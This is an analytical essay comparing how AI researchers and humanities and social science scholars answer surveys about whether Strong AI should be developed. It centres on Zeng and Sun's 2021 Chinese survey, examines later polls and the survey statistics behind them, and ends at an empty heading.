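# Should Strong AI Be Developed? How AI Researchers and Scholars in the Humanities and Social Sciences Differ

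## What the question means and who is being asked

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people in all aspects of intelligence. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about whether they should. The disagreement is partly between professions. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), a survey conducted in China in 2021, found majority support in every profession, with the weakest support among scholars in the humanities and social sciences. This fits the common view that engineers want strong AI and humanists fear it, but events in 2026 fit that view poorly. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of AI development. By September,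 prominent figures in the industry were calling for a slowdown, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

Zeng and Sun defined four terms for the survey. Narrow AI performs particular tasks and cannot extend itself to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) reaches human level in all aspects of intelligence and can do every task that people can do. Superintelligence surpasses people in all those aspects. Strong AI includes both AGI and superintelligence, so a yes to Strong AI covers both, even though someone could easily welcome one and dread the other.

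Outside that survey the words have no settled meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey of the technical literature two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

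Definitions of AGI vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI professionals, used "AGI" to mean a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A respondent who expects AGI in five years may therefore have either level of ability in mind. Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it early on, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, requires only that a system outperform all humans on most cognitive tasks.

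"Strong AI" also has an older and quite different meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) used the phrase for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. "Weak AI" was the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle argued against the strong claim with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

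The man in Searle's story answers perfectly, so Searle's argument leaves open whether a machine could outperform people at everything, which is all that Strong AI in Zeng and Sun's sense requires. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge a system by what it can accomplish, not by how it does so. People still confuse having human-level abilities with having a mind. Some of the Chinese respondents thought Strong AI impossible on the grounds that machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, but it would take a further argument to show that a machine without these could not have human-level abilities.

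### Five questions in one

"Are you for or against Strong AI?" bundles together at least five questions, and surveys differ in which of them they put.

1. *Can anyone build it?* This is a question about engineering and about what intelligence is. Even here, values creep in. When Zeng and Sun asked why Strong AI might be out of reach, some respondents named risk, ethics and public opinion, which are reasons to hold back from a thing rather than signs that it is impossible.
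2. *Will anyone build it?* The answer depends on money, rivalry and politics as well as on science. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, deliberately kept it out of their forecasts. They asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For single tasks they told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to do the work. The dates that newspapers quote from this survey are thus dates for "can".
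3. *May anyone build it?* This one is about permission, in law or in morals. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. A person can think a project foolish and still oppose a ban on it.
4. *Should anyone build it?* Here respondents have to weigh everything up. Zeng and Sun asked it outright, which is rare.
5. *How fast, and on what conditions?* In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Such an answer is a no for today and possibly a yes for later.

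A hypothetical economist who studies wages could think Strong AI is possible, since brains are physical things and engineers have copied other physical things, but doubt that anyone will build it, because narrower systems make money sooner. She might also think nobody should build it, because wages are how most people get their share of what an economy produces, and still oppose a ban because she distrusts the officials who would enforce it. She would drop her objection to building it if governments first found another way to share income. A pollster would count her as an enthusiast if the only question were whether Strong AI is possible, and as an opponent if it were whether Strong AI should exist. Her position is not far from that of *Pacing the Frontier*, a text by employees, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future and calls for the option to buy time on the way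 there.

Some researchers object to surveys that combine these questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace and colleagues' survey. One of his complaints, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, was that several items told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead treated belief in the inevitability of AGI as something that varies among researchers, and checked whether it was associated with particular worries.

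### Who counts as an AI researcher or a humanities scholar

Comparing professions requires a rule for deciding who belongs to each, and every survey has its own. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that this left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the people who answer such invitations are those who are less busy or keen to be heard. Her concern is selection bias, the error that arises when respondents differ from the group they are supposed to represent.

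O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group. They invited people with papers in the AI sections of a large online repository, which brought in engineers who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. The sample's average therefore mostly reflects the views of academics and is weak evidence about opinion inside the frontier labs.

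Older "expert" samples are defined even more loosely. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents for their home discipline. Of the 170 answers, 107 were computer science, 20 philosophy, and 14 psychology or cognitive science. Roughly one in eight of these AI experts was therefore a philosopher, whom Zeng and Sun would presumably have counted among the humanities and social science scholars. Zeng himself is hard to place, since he is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and lists both brain-inspired AI and AI philosophy among his research interests.

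Two research communities are on the border between AI research and the humanities and social sciences. AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from AI systems, above all loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. Many are concerned with existential risk, which means human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over the future. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, labour and power, mostly in systems already in use. The two communities often argue over which problems deserve attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the divide between them in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people of the same category, but that 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects. They classified authors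 by keywords, and a single paper with terms from both lists was enough to count an author as "mixed", so the 51% probably overstates how many people belong to both communities.

AI safety and AI ethics both draw on engineering and the humanities. Roytburg and Miller trace the origins of AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superintelligence, and engineers turned their worries into a technical programme only later. AI ethics includes many computer scientists who test systems for bias. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, dropped the two-way split when they surveyed 93 researchers in the combined field. Respondents described themselves as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), working on governance, which includes law, policy and economics (25), or normative, which is mainly philosophy (10).

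The phrase "humanities and social science scholars" covers at least as much variety. Philosophers may study what a mind is or what present people owe to future ones. Economists study growth and wages, sociologists study institutions and who holds power in them, and historians and literary scholars study past technologies and the stories people tell about machines. There is no obvious reason for them to agree about Strong AI, and a survey that puts them in a single category cannot show whether they do.

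### The same word, different machines

People in different lines of work may not picture the same thing when they hear "AI". In 2019, Krafft, Young and colleagues studied this using two surveys of AI researchers, of 98 and 86 people, and 40 policy documents that governments, nonprofits and companies had published since 2017 (*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, 2020). They sorted definitions using a scheme from a standard textbook. It separates "human" definitions, based on whether a machine thinks or behaves like a person, from "ideal" definitions, based on whether it reasons correctly or reaches its goals, even if it is nothing like a person.

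The researchers tended to prefer ideal definitions. In the survey of 86, 65% chose an ideal example as the best of the definitions offered. In the survey of 98, only 18 people wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions were ideal. Among the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with people, and 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The word "human" also appeared less often in the researchers' definitions (28%) than in those in the documents (62%).

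Eighteen written definitions are very few, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56%. The result from the 86 is more reliable. Companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI wrote some of the policy documents, which weakens that side of the comparison. Krafft and colleagues also did not survey humanities scholars, so extending the findings from policy documents to history professors is a guess. Their finding is still relevant to how people understand the question, because strong AI is defined by comparison with human beings, and most of these researchers would not have chosen to describe AI in those terms. In 2019 the researchers were also more likely to link AI to present problems than to distant ones. 82% agreed that economic inequality was a relevant issue for AI research and 83% agreed that oppression and discrimination were, compared with 42% for existential threats.

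### What AI can do in December 2026

Zeng and Sun surveyed their respondents in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and Grace and colleagues surveyed theirs in autumn 2023. Both groups of respondents were judging much weaker systems than today's. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song reports that frontier AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real-world software. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading labs. The abilities of AI systems remain uneven, or "jagged" as Burnell and colleagues describe them, meaning that a system can do better than most people in one area of thinking and worse than most in another.

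Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* measured models against a well-educated adult and scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, since her company's model codes about as well as its top engineers. Strong AI in Zeng and Sun's sense requires human level in every respect, which no system has reached. But according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That would make recursive self-improvement possible, where AI systems design and train their successors, which may accelerate progress.

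## The Chinese survey that compared the professions

Zeng and Sun ran a 13-question online survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021. They posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on WeChat, China's main messaging app, through groups of friends and through Moments, the app's feed of personal posts. People answered anonymously on a phone or computer and could skip any question. The team received 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032.

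Zeng and Sun sorted the respondents into five groups. The percentages they report correspond to 146 AI scholars (14.15%), 152 people who develop AI technology (14.73%), 282 people in other natural sciences (27.33%), 55 scholars in the humanities and social sciences (5.33%) and 397 people in other professions (38.47%). Any comparison between AI researchers and humanities scholars therefore relies on by far the smallest group in the survey.

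Sixty-three of the 1,032 respondents held academic honours, such as a fellowship of the China Computer Federation or the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the others, they took part at the invitation of four professional bodies, and Zeng and Sun report their answers separately.

Neither route produces a random sample. Most respondents were young or middle-aged, and the link first circulated among contacts of an institute that builds AI and a centre that studies its ethics. A historian who received it probably had a friend in the field or was already interested in AI. That could make the 55 humanities and social science scholars friendlier to AI than their colleagues, or more alert to its dangers, and we cannot tell which from the results. Zeng and Sun also do not break the professions down by age or sex, so age could explain part of any difference between professions.

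Zeng and Sun present the survey's early date as a strength. Few people in China were discussing Strong AI in mid-2021, so they think the answers reflect respondents' original views. Respondents were not repeating news coverage of ChatGPT, but many may have been giving a first opinion about a term they had only just seen defined.

### What the respondents answered

Large majorities thought that Strong AI should be developed and that it would pose existential risks to humanity. The honoured experts answered much like everyone else.

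| Question | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Can Strong AI be achieved? | No overall figure; over 76% in the AI groups | 80.65% |
| Should it be developed? | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Does it pose existential risks? | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Can it coexist harmoniously with humans? | about 69% | 69.35% |
| Are humans willing to coexist harmoniously with it? | about 69% | 75.81% |

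The two figures for coexistence in the whole sample are 68.51% and 68.99%. Zeng and Sun are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which question, but the figures differ by only five people.

Zeng and Sun found no significant difference between the professions on whether Strong AI can be achieved. Some of the honoured experts who doubted it argued that computing still rests on mathematical logic and that such logic cannot capture how human societies behave. Others thought current scientific methods cannot reproduce the way human intelligence forms.

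The most popular answer on when Strong AI would arrive was 2050, and the second most popular was "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89.08% of all respondents, and 87.88% of the two AI groups, chose a date. These totals include "after 2120", so they have no end date and show only that about one person in nine did not pick a date. They cannot support Zeng and Sun's conclusion that Chinese scholars expect Strong AI somewhat later than the AI scholars in a 2018 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, 90% of whom, by their account, put the date at around 2109.

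Respondents with technical training (AI scholars, AI developers and natural scientists) were more likely to answer "never" than humanities scholars and people in other professions. The answers on timing fit poorly with those on feasibility. Only a little over 76% of the AI groups thought Strong AI achievable, but nearly 88% gave a date for it, so some people apparently gave a date without having said it was possible.

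Zeng and Sun asked the honoured experts which animal's level autonomous AI would reach, at most, by 2030. By "autonomous" they meant able to adapt to challenges from its surroundings. The counts here assume 62 answers, which fits the percentages. Thirteen people chose the fruit fly, ten the rat, and five each the marmoset, the zebrafish and the roundworm *C. elegans*. Only three chose humans. The other 21 expected no such system by then or thought it impossible. Most of these experts therefore thought Strong AI was a long way off when they approved of developing it.

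In open answers about the risks, respondents worried most often that people could not control Strong AI. They also named unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, and rule by machines. When asked about benefits, 73.06% named some, most often higher productivity from machines that take over or strengthen human mental work. Another 22.97% left the question blank. The remaining 3.97%, or 41 people, saw no benefits, were unsure what they would be, or thought the harms greater. Since 236 people did not say that Strong AI should be developed, most of them must have named a benefit or left the question blank.

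### Many respondents both feared it and wanted it

Zeng and Sun do not report how many people gave both answers, but the totals set a minimum. If 77.13% favoured development and 68.41% expected existential risks, the two groups must overlap by at least

77.13 + 68.41 − 100 = 45.54%.

At least 470 of the 706 respondents who expected existential risks, or about two-thirds, also wanted Strong AI developed. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 53% of all respondents would have held both. The opinions don't contradict each other, since a person might think the risk is small or the benefits are worth it.

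The totals do not show whether expecting existential risks made people less likely to support development. If only 470 people both expected such risks and supported development, the fewest the totals allow, then 67% of those who expected risks supported it, as did all 326 of the other respondents. At the other extreme, all 706 who expected risks supported development, compared with only 28% of the rest. Both patterns fit the totals that Zeng and Sun published. They did not publish a table of one answer against the other, which would show how far support differed between the two groups.

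The honoured experts were slightly more worried than the average respondent and slightly more in favour of development, but the differences are too small to mean much. Their 72.13% on risk fits 44 of the 61 who answered, compared with about 42 at the whole sample's average rate. Their 79.03% on development fits 49 of 62, compared with an expected 48. The dangers they listed included the lack of any trustworthy guarantee, competition with humans for resources and the unlimited lifespan of a machine. Their reasons to go ahead included preventing natural disasters and exploring the universe.

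### How solid the gap is

Among humanities and social science scholars, 35 of 55 (63.64%) thought that Strong AI should be developed. Zeng and Sun describe this as the lowest share of any profession. They give the figures for AI scholars and AI developers only in a chart, so a test based on their text can only compare the 55 scholars with all other respondents.

In the whole sample 796 people were in favour. Taking away the 35 leaves 761 out of the other 977, or 77.9%. The gap is 14.3 percentage points. To judge whether chance could produce it, one divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that random sampling would create between two groups of these sizes if they held the same view:

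z = (0.779 − 0.636) / √(0.771 × 0.229 × (1/55 + 1/977)) ≈ 0.143 / 0.058 ≈ 2.4

A z of 2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014, which means that if the two groups really agreed, random sampling would still produce a gap at least this wide in about one of every seventy surveys. A stricter version of the test, which adjusts for small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.022. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

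This probably makes the gap look more certain than it is. Zeng and Sun compared five professions and highlighted the lowest, which gave five chances for a group to come out low by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives about 0.07. That correction is too strict for anyone who had predicted that the humanities would come last, as many people would have.

The result also depends on very few people. Eight more approving answers among the 55 humanities and social science scholars would have closed the gap, and just two more would have raised the uncorrected p-value to about 0.07. With 35 of the 55 approving, the 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 50%, an even split, to 75%, nearly the same as the other respondents. These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of their professions, which they were not,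 so the real uncertainty is larger.

"Everybody else" also represents AI researchers poorly, since about 70% of those 977 people worked outside AI. Zeng and Sun describe AI scholars and practitioners as more optimistic than people in other fields, so the gap between them and the humanities scholars is presumably at least 14 points. The direction of the gap is plausible, but we know very little about its size.

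### Whether the gap reflects greater concern

Zeng and Sun say the figure is low because humanities and social science scholars are more concerned about the ethics and safety of Strong AI. Their own results support this only weakly.

If concern about safety explained the gap, the humanities scholars should stand out on the question about existential risk. Zeng and Sun report, without giving figures, that people outside AI were more often convinced of the risk than people in AI. The people outside AI include the natural scientists and 397 people in other professions, as well as the 55 humanities scholars. Yet Zeng and Sun also report that the natural scientists, like the AI professionals, were more favourable to development than the humanities scholars. If the natural scientists shared the greater worry, it did not lower their approval to the level of the humanities scholars, and something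 besides fear of extinction would have to explain the difference.

The answers on coexistence give the explanation a little more support. Humanities and social science scholars were slightly less likely than others to think humans and Strong AI could live together in harmony. But in a group of 55, each person accounts for nearly two percentage points, so a slight difference may reflect the answers of one or two people.

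Ethics is even harder to test. Respondents wrote about unemployment, inequality and unfairness in their open answers, but Zeng and Sun pool these answers across the professions. They name ethical concern as the main influence on whether participants thought Strong AI should be developed, again without separating the professions or comparing supporters with opponents. They also do not report how likely or serious respondents thought the risks were, whom they would trust to build Strong AI, or under what conditions they would accept it. The 20 humanities scholars who did not say yes may have feared the technology, expected little from it or distrusted the companies behind it. Zeng and Sun do not state how many of the 20 answered no, so some may have been undecided.

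The single term "Strong AI" also makes the two groups' answers harder to compare. If humanities scholars were more likely than engineers to picture superintelligence when they read the definition, the groups could have answered differently even if they agreed about both kinds of machine.

### Later surveys in China

The closest successor came from the same team less than two years later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reported what 566 people in China thought of the proposed pause. Zeng, who founded the centre, and Sun were among the paper's authors.

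Opinion split almost evenly three ways: about 33% supported a pause (including the 5.65% who wanted it to cover all large models), 31% opposed one, and 30% thought it would have no effect. People in the humanities and social sciences, psychology, cognitive science, biology and health care supported a pause more than people in AI and computer science did. Humanities and social science respondents also worried more than most about the effects of large models on society. The difference runs in the same direction as in the 2021 result, although a person who wants a pause may still want Strong AI in the end.

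The survey also suggests that the professions differed only modestly. Among large-model researchers and other AI researchers, at least 27% backed a pause of one kind or the other, and the centre did not consider this significantly lower than in other fields. Large-model researchers were the most clearly opposed, with 45.71% rejecting a pause. There was hardly any disagreement that every large model used in public services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework. Some 93% of AI researchers outside large-model work agreed, very close to the share in the humanities and social sciences, as did 81% of large-model researchers.

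These figures share some of the weaknesses of the 2021 ones. The centre again used an online questionnaire and reported most results by field only in charts. Some groups must have been very small. The 23.52% of psychologists and cognitive scientists who expected negative effects on society could be as few as four people out of 17. The same researchers ran both surveys, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

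Other Chinese surveys do not compare professions. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 and did not report results by field of study. About 35% supported a six-month pause and 43% opposed one. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, far below the 68% who had expected existential risks from Strong AI in 2021. The questions differ, since Corvino and Li asked about AI in general rather than Strong AI, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either number as what educated Chinese people believe.

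The student survey does resemble the 2021 answers on timing in one respect. Students at Tsinghua, the more scientific of the two universities, were less likely than students at Peking University to think that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. However, a student's university is only a rough guide to their field of study.

In March 2024, a poll by the Chinese news outlet The Paper found that 63% of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to a loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) describes the poll as the only relevant new one in half a year. It also says that no Chinese poll is fully representative, and that those touching on the most advanced AI are not representative at all. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and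 governance.

### How others have cited the survey

Because there is little other evidence about Chinese opinion in general, writers outside China have relied on the 2021 survey, and several have misread it. The clearest error is in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Fu (2025) wrote that the latest available survey, by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had found most experts negative about the development of large language models. Fu cited a publication by Zeng's centre dated 12 March 2023, before the pause letter existed, so Fu almost certainly meant the survey about Strong AI rather than the one about the pause.

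Zeng and Sun did not ask about large language models, and most of their respondents, including 79% of the honoured experts, favoured developing Strong AI. The data were not the latest either. Fu warns in a note that the survey appeared before China's first AI chatbot and that opinions may have changed, but does not mention that the answers dated from 2021. Even the centre's later survey, which did concern large models, would not support Fu's claim, since 86% of its respondents expected further work on such models to be good for society.

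Corvino and Li, writing in the same Jamestown journal a year earlier, made a different mistake by reporting that around 90% of respondents thought Strong AI would appear only "after 2120". That figure was the share who chose any date at all, and the most popular date was 2050. The error is easy to make from Zeng and Sun's English summary, where they wrote that around 90% of participants believed "after 2120" would be "even more promising". Corvino and Li also described the respondents as students and scholars in AI-related fields, although only 29% belonged to the two AI groups.

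The executive summary of Concordia AI's 2023 report, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, mentions a survey that must be this one or one very like it. Respondents saw existential risks in AGI but still wanted it developed, which Concordia AI took as a sign that they believed the risks could be controlled. The 69% who thought harmonious coexistence was possible give this reading some support, but the worry that Zeng and Sun's respondents wrote down most often was that Strong AI would be uncontrollable.

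Zeng and Sun argued that preventing the development of Strong AI would go against the views of the majority in the survey. They recommended researching its ethical problems before it arrives, with the whole of society taking part. But the respondents were people who happened to receive a WeChat link, and a majority of them is weak support for a policy on a matter that Zeng and Sun themselves say concerns the future of all humanity.

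Zeng has since become one of the better-known Chinese voices for caution. He signed both the 2023 pause letter and a statement that year on the risk of extinction, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026) carries excerpts from an interview in which he explains why safety should come first. The Chinese text of that interview, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, whereas the 2021 survey had combined them. Zeng describes AGI as an information-processing tool near or at human level, with wide uses. Superintelligence, he says, would be close to a living being, with a will of its own and thoughts that people would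 struggle to understand or control. His interviewer, the People's Daily commentator Peng Fei, remarks that people talk about AGI with enthusiasm but about superintelligence with misgivings.

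## What surveys of AI researchers show

In the Chinese survey, AI scholars and developers were more optimistic about Strong AI than people in other fields. In international surveys, most AI researchers expect AI to bring more benefits than risks, but they disagree about whether AGI is coming and how fast AI should advance. Most surveys didn't include a question about whether anyone should build Strong AI, so one has to infer respondents' views from their answers to related questions.

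### How fast AI should advance

More than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026). Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

"Slowing or stopping" can mean anything from a few more months of testing before each release to a permanent end to the work, so most of that majority could still want Strong AI. The respondents also may not represent the whole profession, since worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about risk.

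Two years earlier, a much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked respondents how far they agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the first results were published in March 2025 as *Visions, values, voices*. Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), which leaves about three in ten who did neither.

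The four in ten who disagreed may not have wanted a slowdown. A researcher content with the pace of 2024 could reject "as quickly as possible" because it seems to leave no room for testing or regulation. The answers of the 29% who agreed are easier to interpret because the wording is so strong, but the statement was about AI in general. Someone who wants better software for reading medical scans could agree with it without caring about AGI.

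In the 2024 survey, 40% of researchers were against maximum speed, and in the 2026 survey a majority favored slowing or stopping. Researchers may well have become more cautious as AI systems improved, but the change in wording alone could explain the difference. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers already disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

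Another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, came closer to asking whether AGI should be the goal. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. However, respondents had to choose between these aims, and many might want both.

### Whether AGI is inevitable

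In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Researchers could disagree for technical reasons, such as doubts about current methods, or political ones, such as confidence that governments will intervene. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so respondents also had different machines in mind.

In the survey of the scientific society's members, 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the UCL result, since a person may expect AGI to come from an approach nobody has found yet.

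Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI). Non-believers more often named hype (10%, compared with 2% of believers).

Belief in AGI therefore went together with both more enthusiasm and more fear. Someone who thinks AGI will never exist has little reason to feel either. Besides people who fear superintelligence, opponents of rapid development may include researchers who think the race to AGI is a waste of money.

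### Benefits and harms

In the UCL survey, 54% of respondents said AI's benefits were greater than its risks, 33% said the two were about equal and 9% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues compared these answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, in which 28% thought the risks were greater. The UCL sample was international, but the researchers based in the UK did not differ much from the rest.

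The researchers and the public disagreed mostly about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Three-quarters of the researchers expected better access to education, and 72% expected AI to make jobs easier. Both groups had disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms. The fourth was reduced social contact for the researchers and worse customer service for the public.

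Zeng and Sun attributed the lower support among humanities and social science scholars in the Chinese survey to greater concern about ethics and safety. But those scholars may have differed from AI researchers in the same way the British public did, sharing many of the researchers' fears but expecting fewer benefits. Zeng and Sun did not publish the results that would test this, and professors of history or law may not resemble the general public.

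Working in technology may not by itself change a person's view. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of AI practitioners and the public, found no statistically significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology outside AI and those who did not. Most respondents were European millennials, and the survey was available only in English, so this is weak evidence at best.

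Many AI researchers see both large benefits and large risks. In a study published in 2025 and summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers.

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
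| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, and it was twice the size of the group that was simply positive. Asking whether benefits outweigh risks hides this ambivalence, because a researcher who expects enormous benefits and slightly smaller dangers gives the same answer as one who expects modest benefits and no dangers. The two might want very different rules. In a Pew Research Center survey, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

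All these results come from the minority of researchers who answer surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire, matching the reported response rate of 7.6%. They analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. In a sample of this size, chance would rarely shift a percentage by more than about 1.5 points, but selection bias could shift it much further.

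If researchers who thought the risks greater than the benefits were half as likely as others to take part, the 9% in the sample would correspond to about 17% of the people invited. If they were twice as likely, it would correspond to about 5%. They would be a small minority in either case. The result on speed is less secure, because the opponents of maximum speed would lose their lead if they were one and a half times as likely to answer as its supporters.

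### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

About 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. People have cited the first figure as evidence that researchers are not worried about extinction and the second as evidence that they are.

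The UCL figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer classifying them by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype about extinction.

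But respondents who could name only one worry had to leave out any others. When the UCL respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% chose misinformation, but under 9% named it when they had to give a single worry. Similarly, four in ten rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, but only 1.6% gave the speed of development as their greatest worry. Many more than the 3.4% who named existential risk could therefore take it seriously, but the open question doesn't measure how many.

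The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of them. They kept worries about powerful AI in five separate categories: existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%).

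These five add up to 12%, more than any single category in the table. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some of these answers were about present systems. For example, one person worried about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. Even so, a different grouping would have made concern about powerful AI look like one of the main worries rather than a marginal one. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

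Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents had to consider this outcome even if they would never have raised it themselves. The median answer was 5%, which means that half of the answers were 5% or higher and half were 5% or lower, not that 5% of researchers expect extinction. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity, which Scientific American criticised, also left out the possibility that people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

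A researcher could be almost sure that AI will flood the internet with false information and put the chance of extinction at 5%. If a survey asked her for one worry, she might well write "misinformation", because it is happening already. If all AI researchers thought as she does, the first survey would find that none of them worried most about extinction, and the second, which asked for a probability, would report a median of 5%.

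O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their open question that AI researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. That conclusion goes further than their results support, because just over half of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and most people would not call a machine with human-level abilities a normal technology. The open answers do show that, in the summer of 2024, AI researchers thought first of harms caused by people using AI. Tech Brew points out that the survey took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

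### The dispute over the 2023 survey

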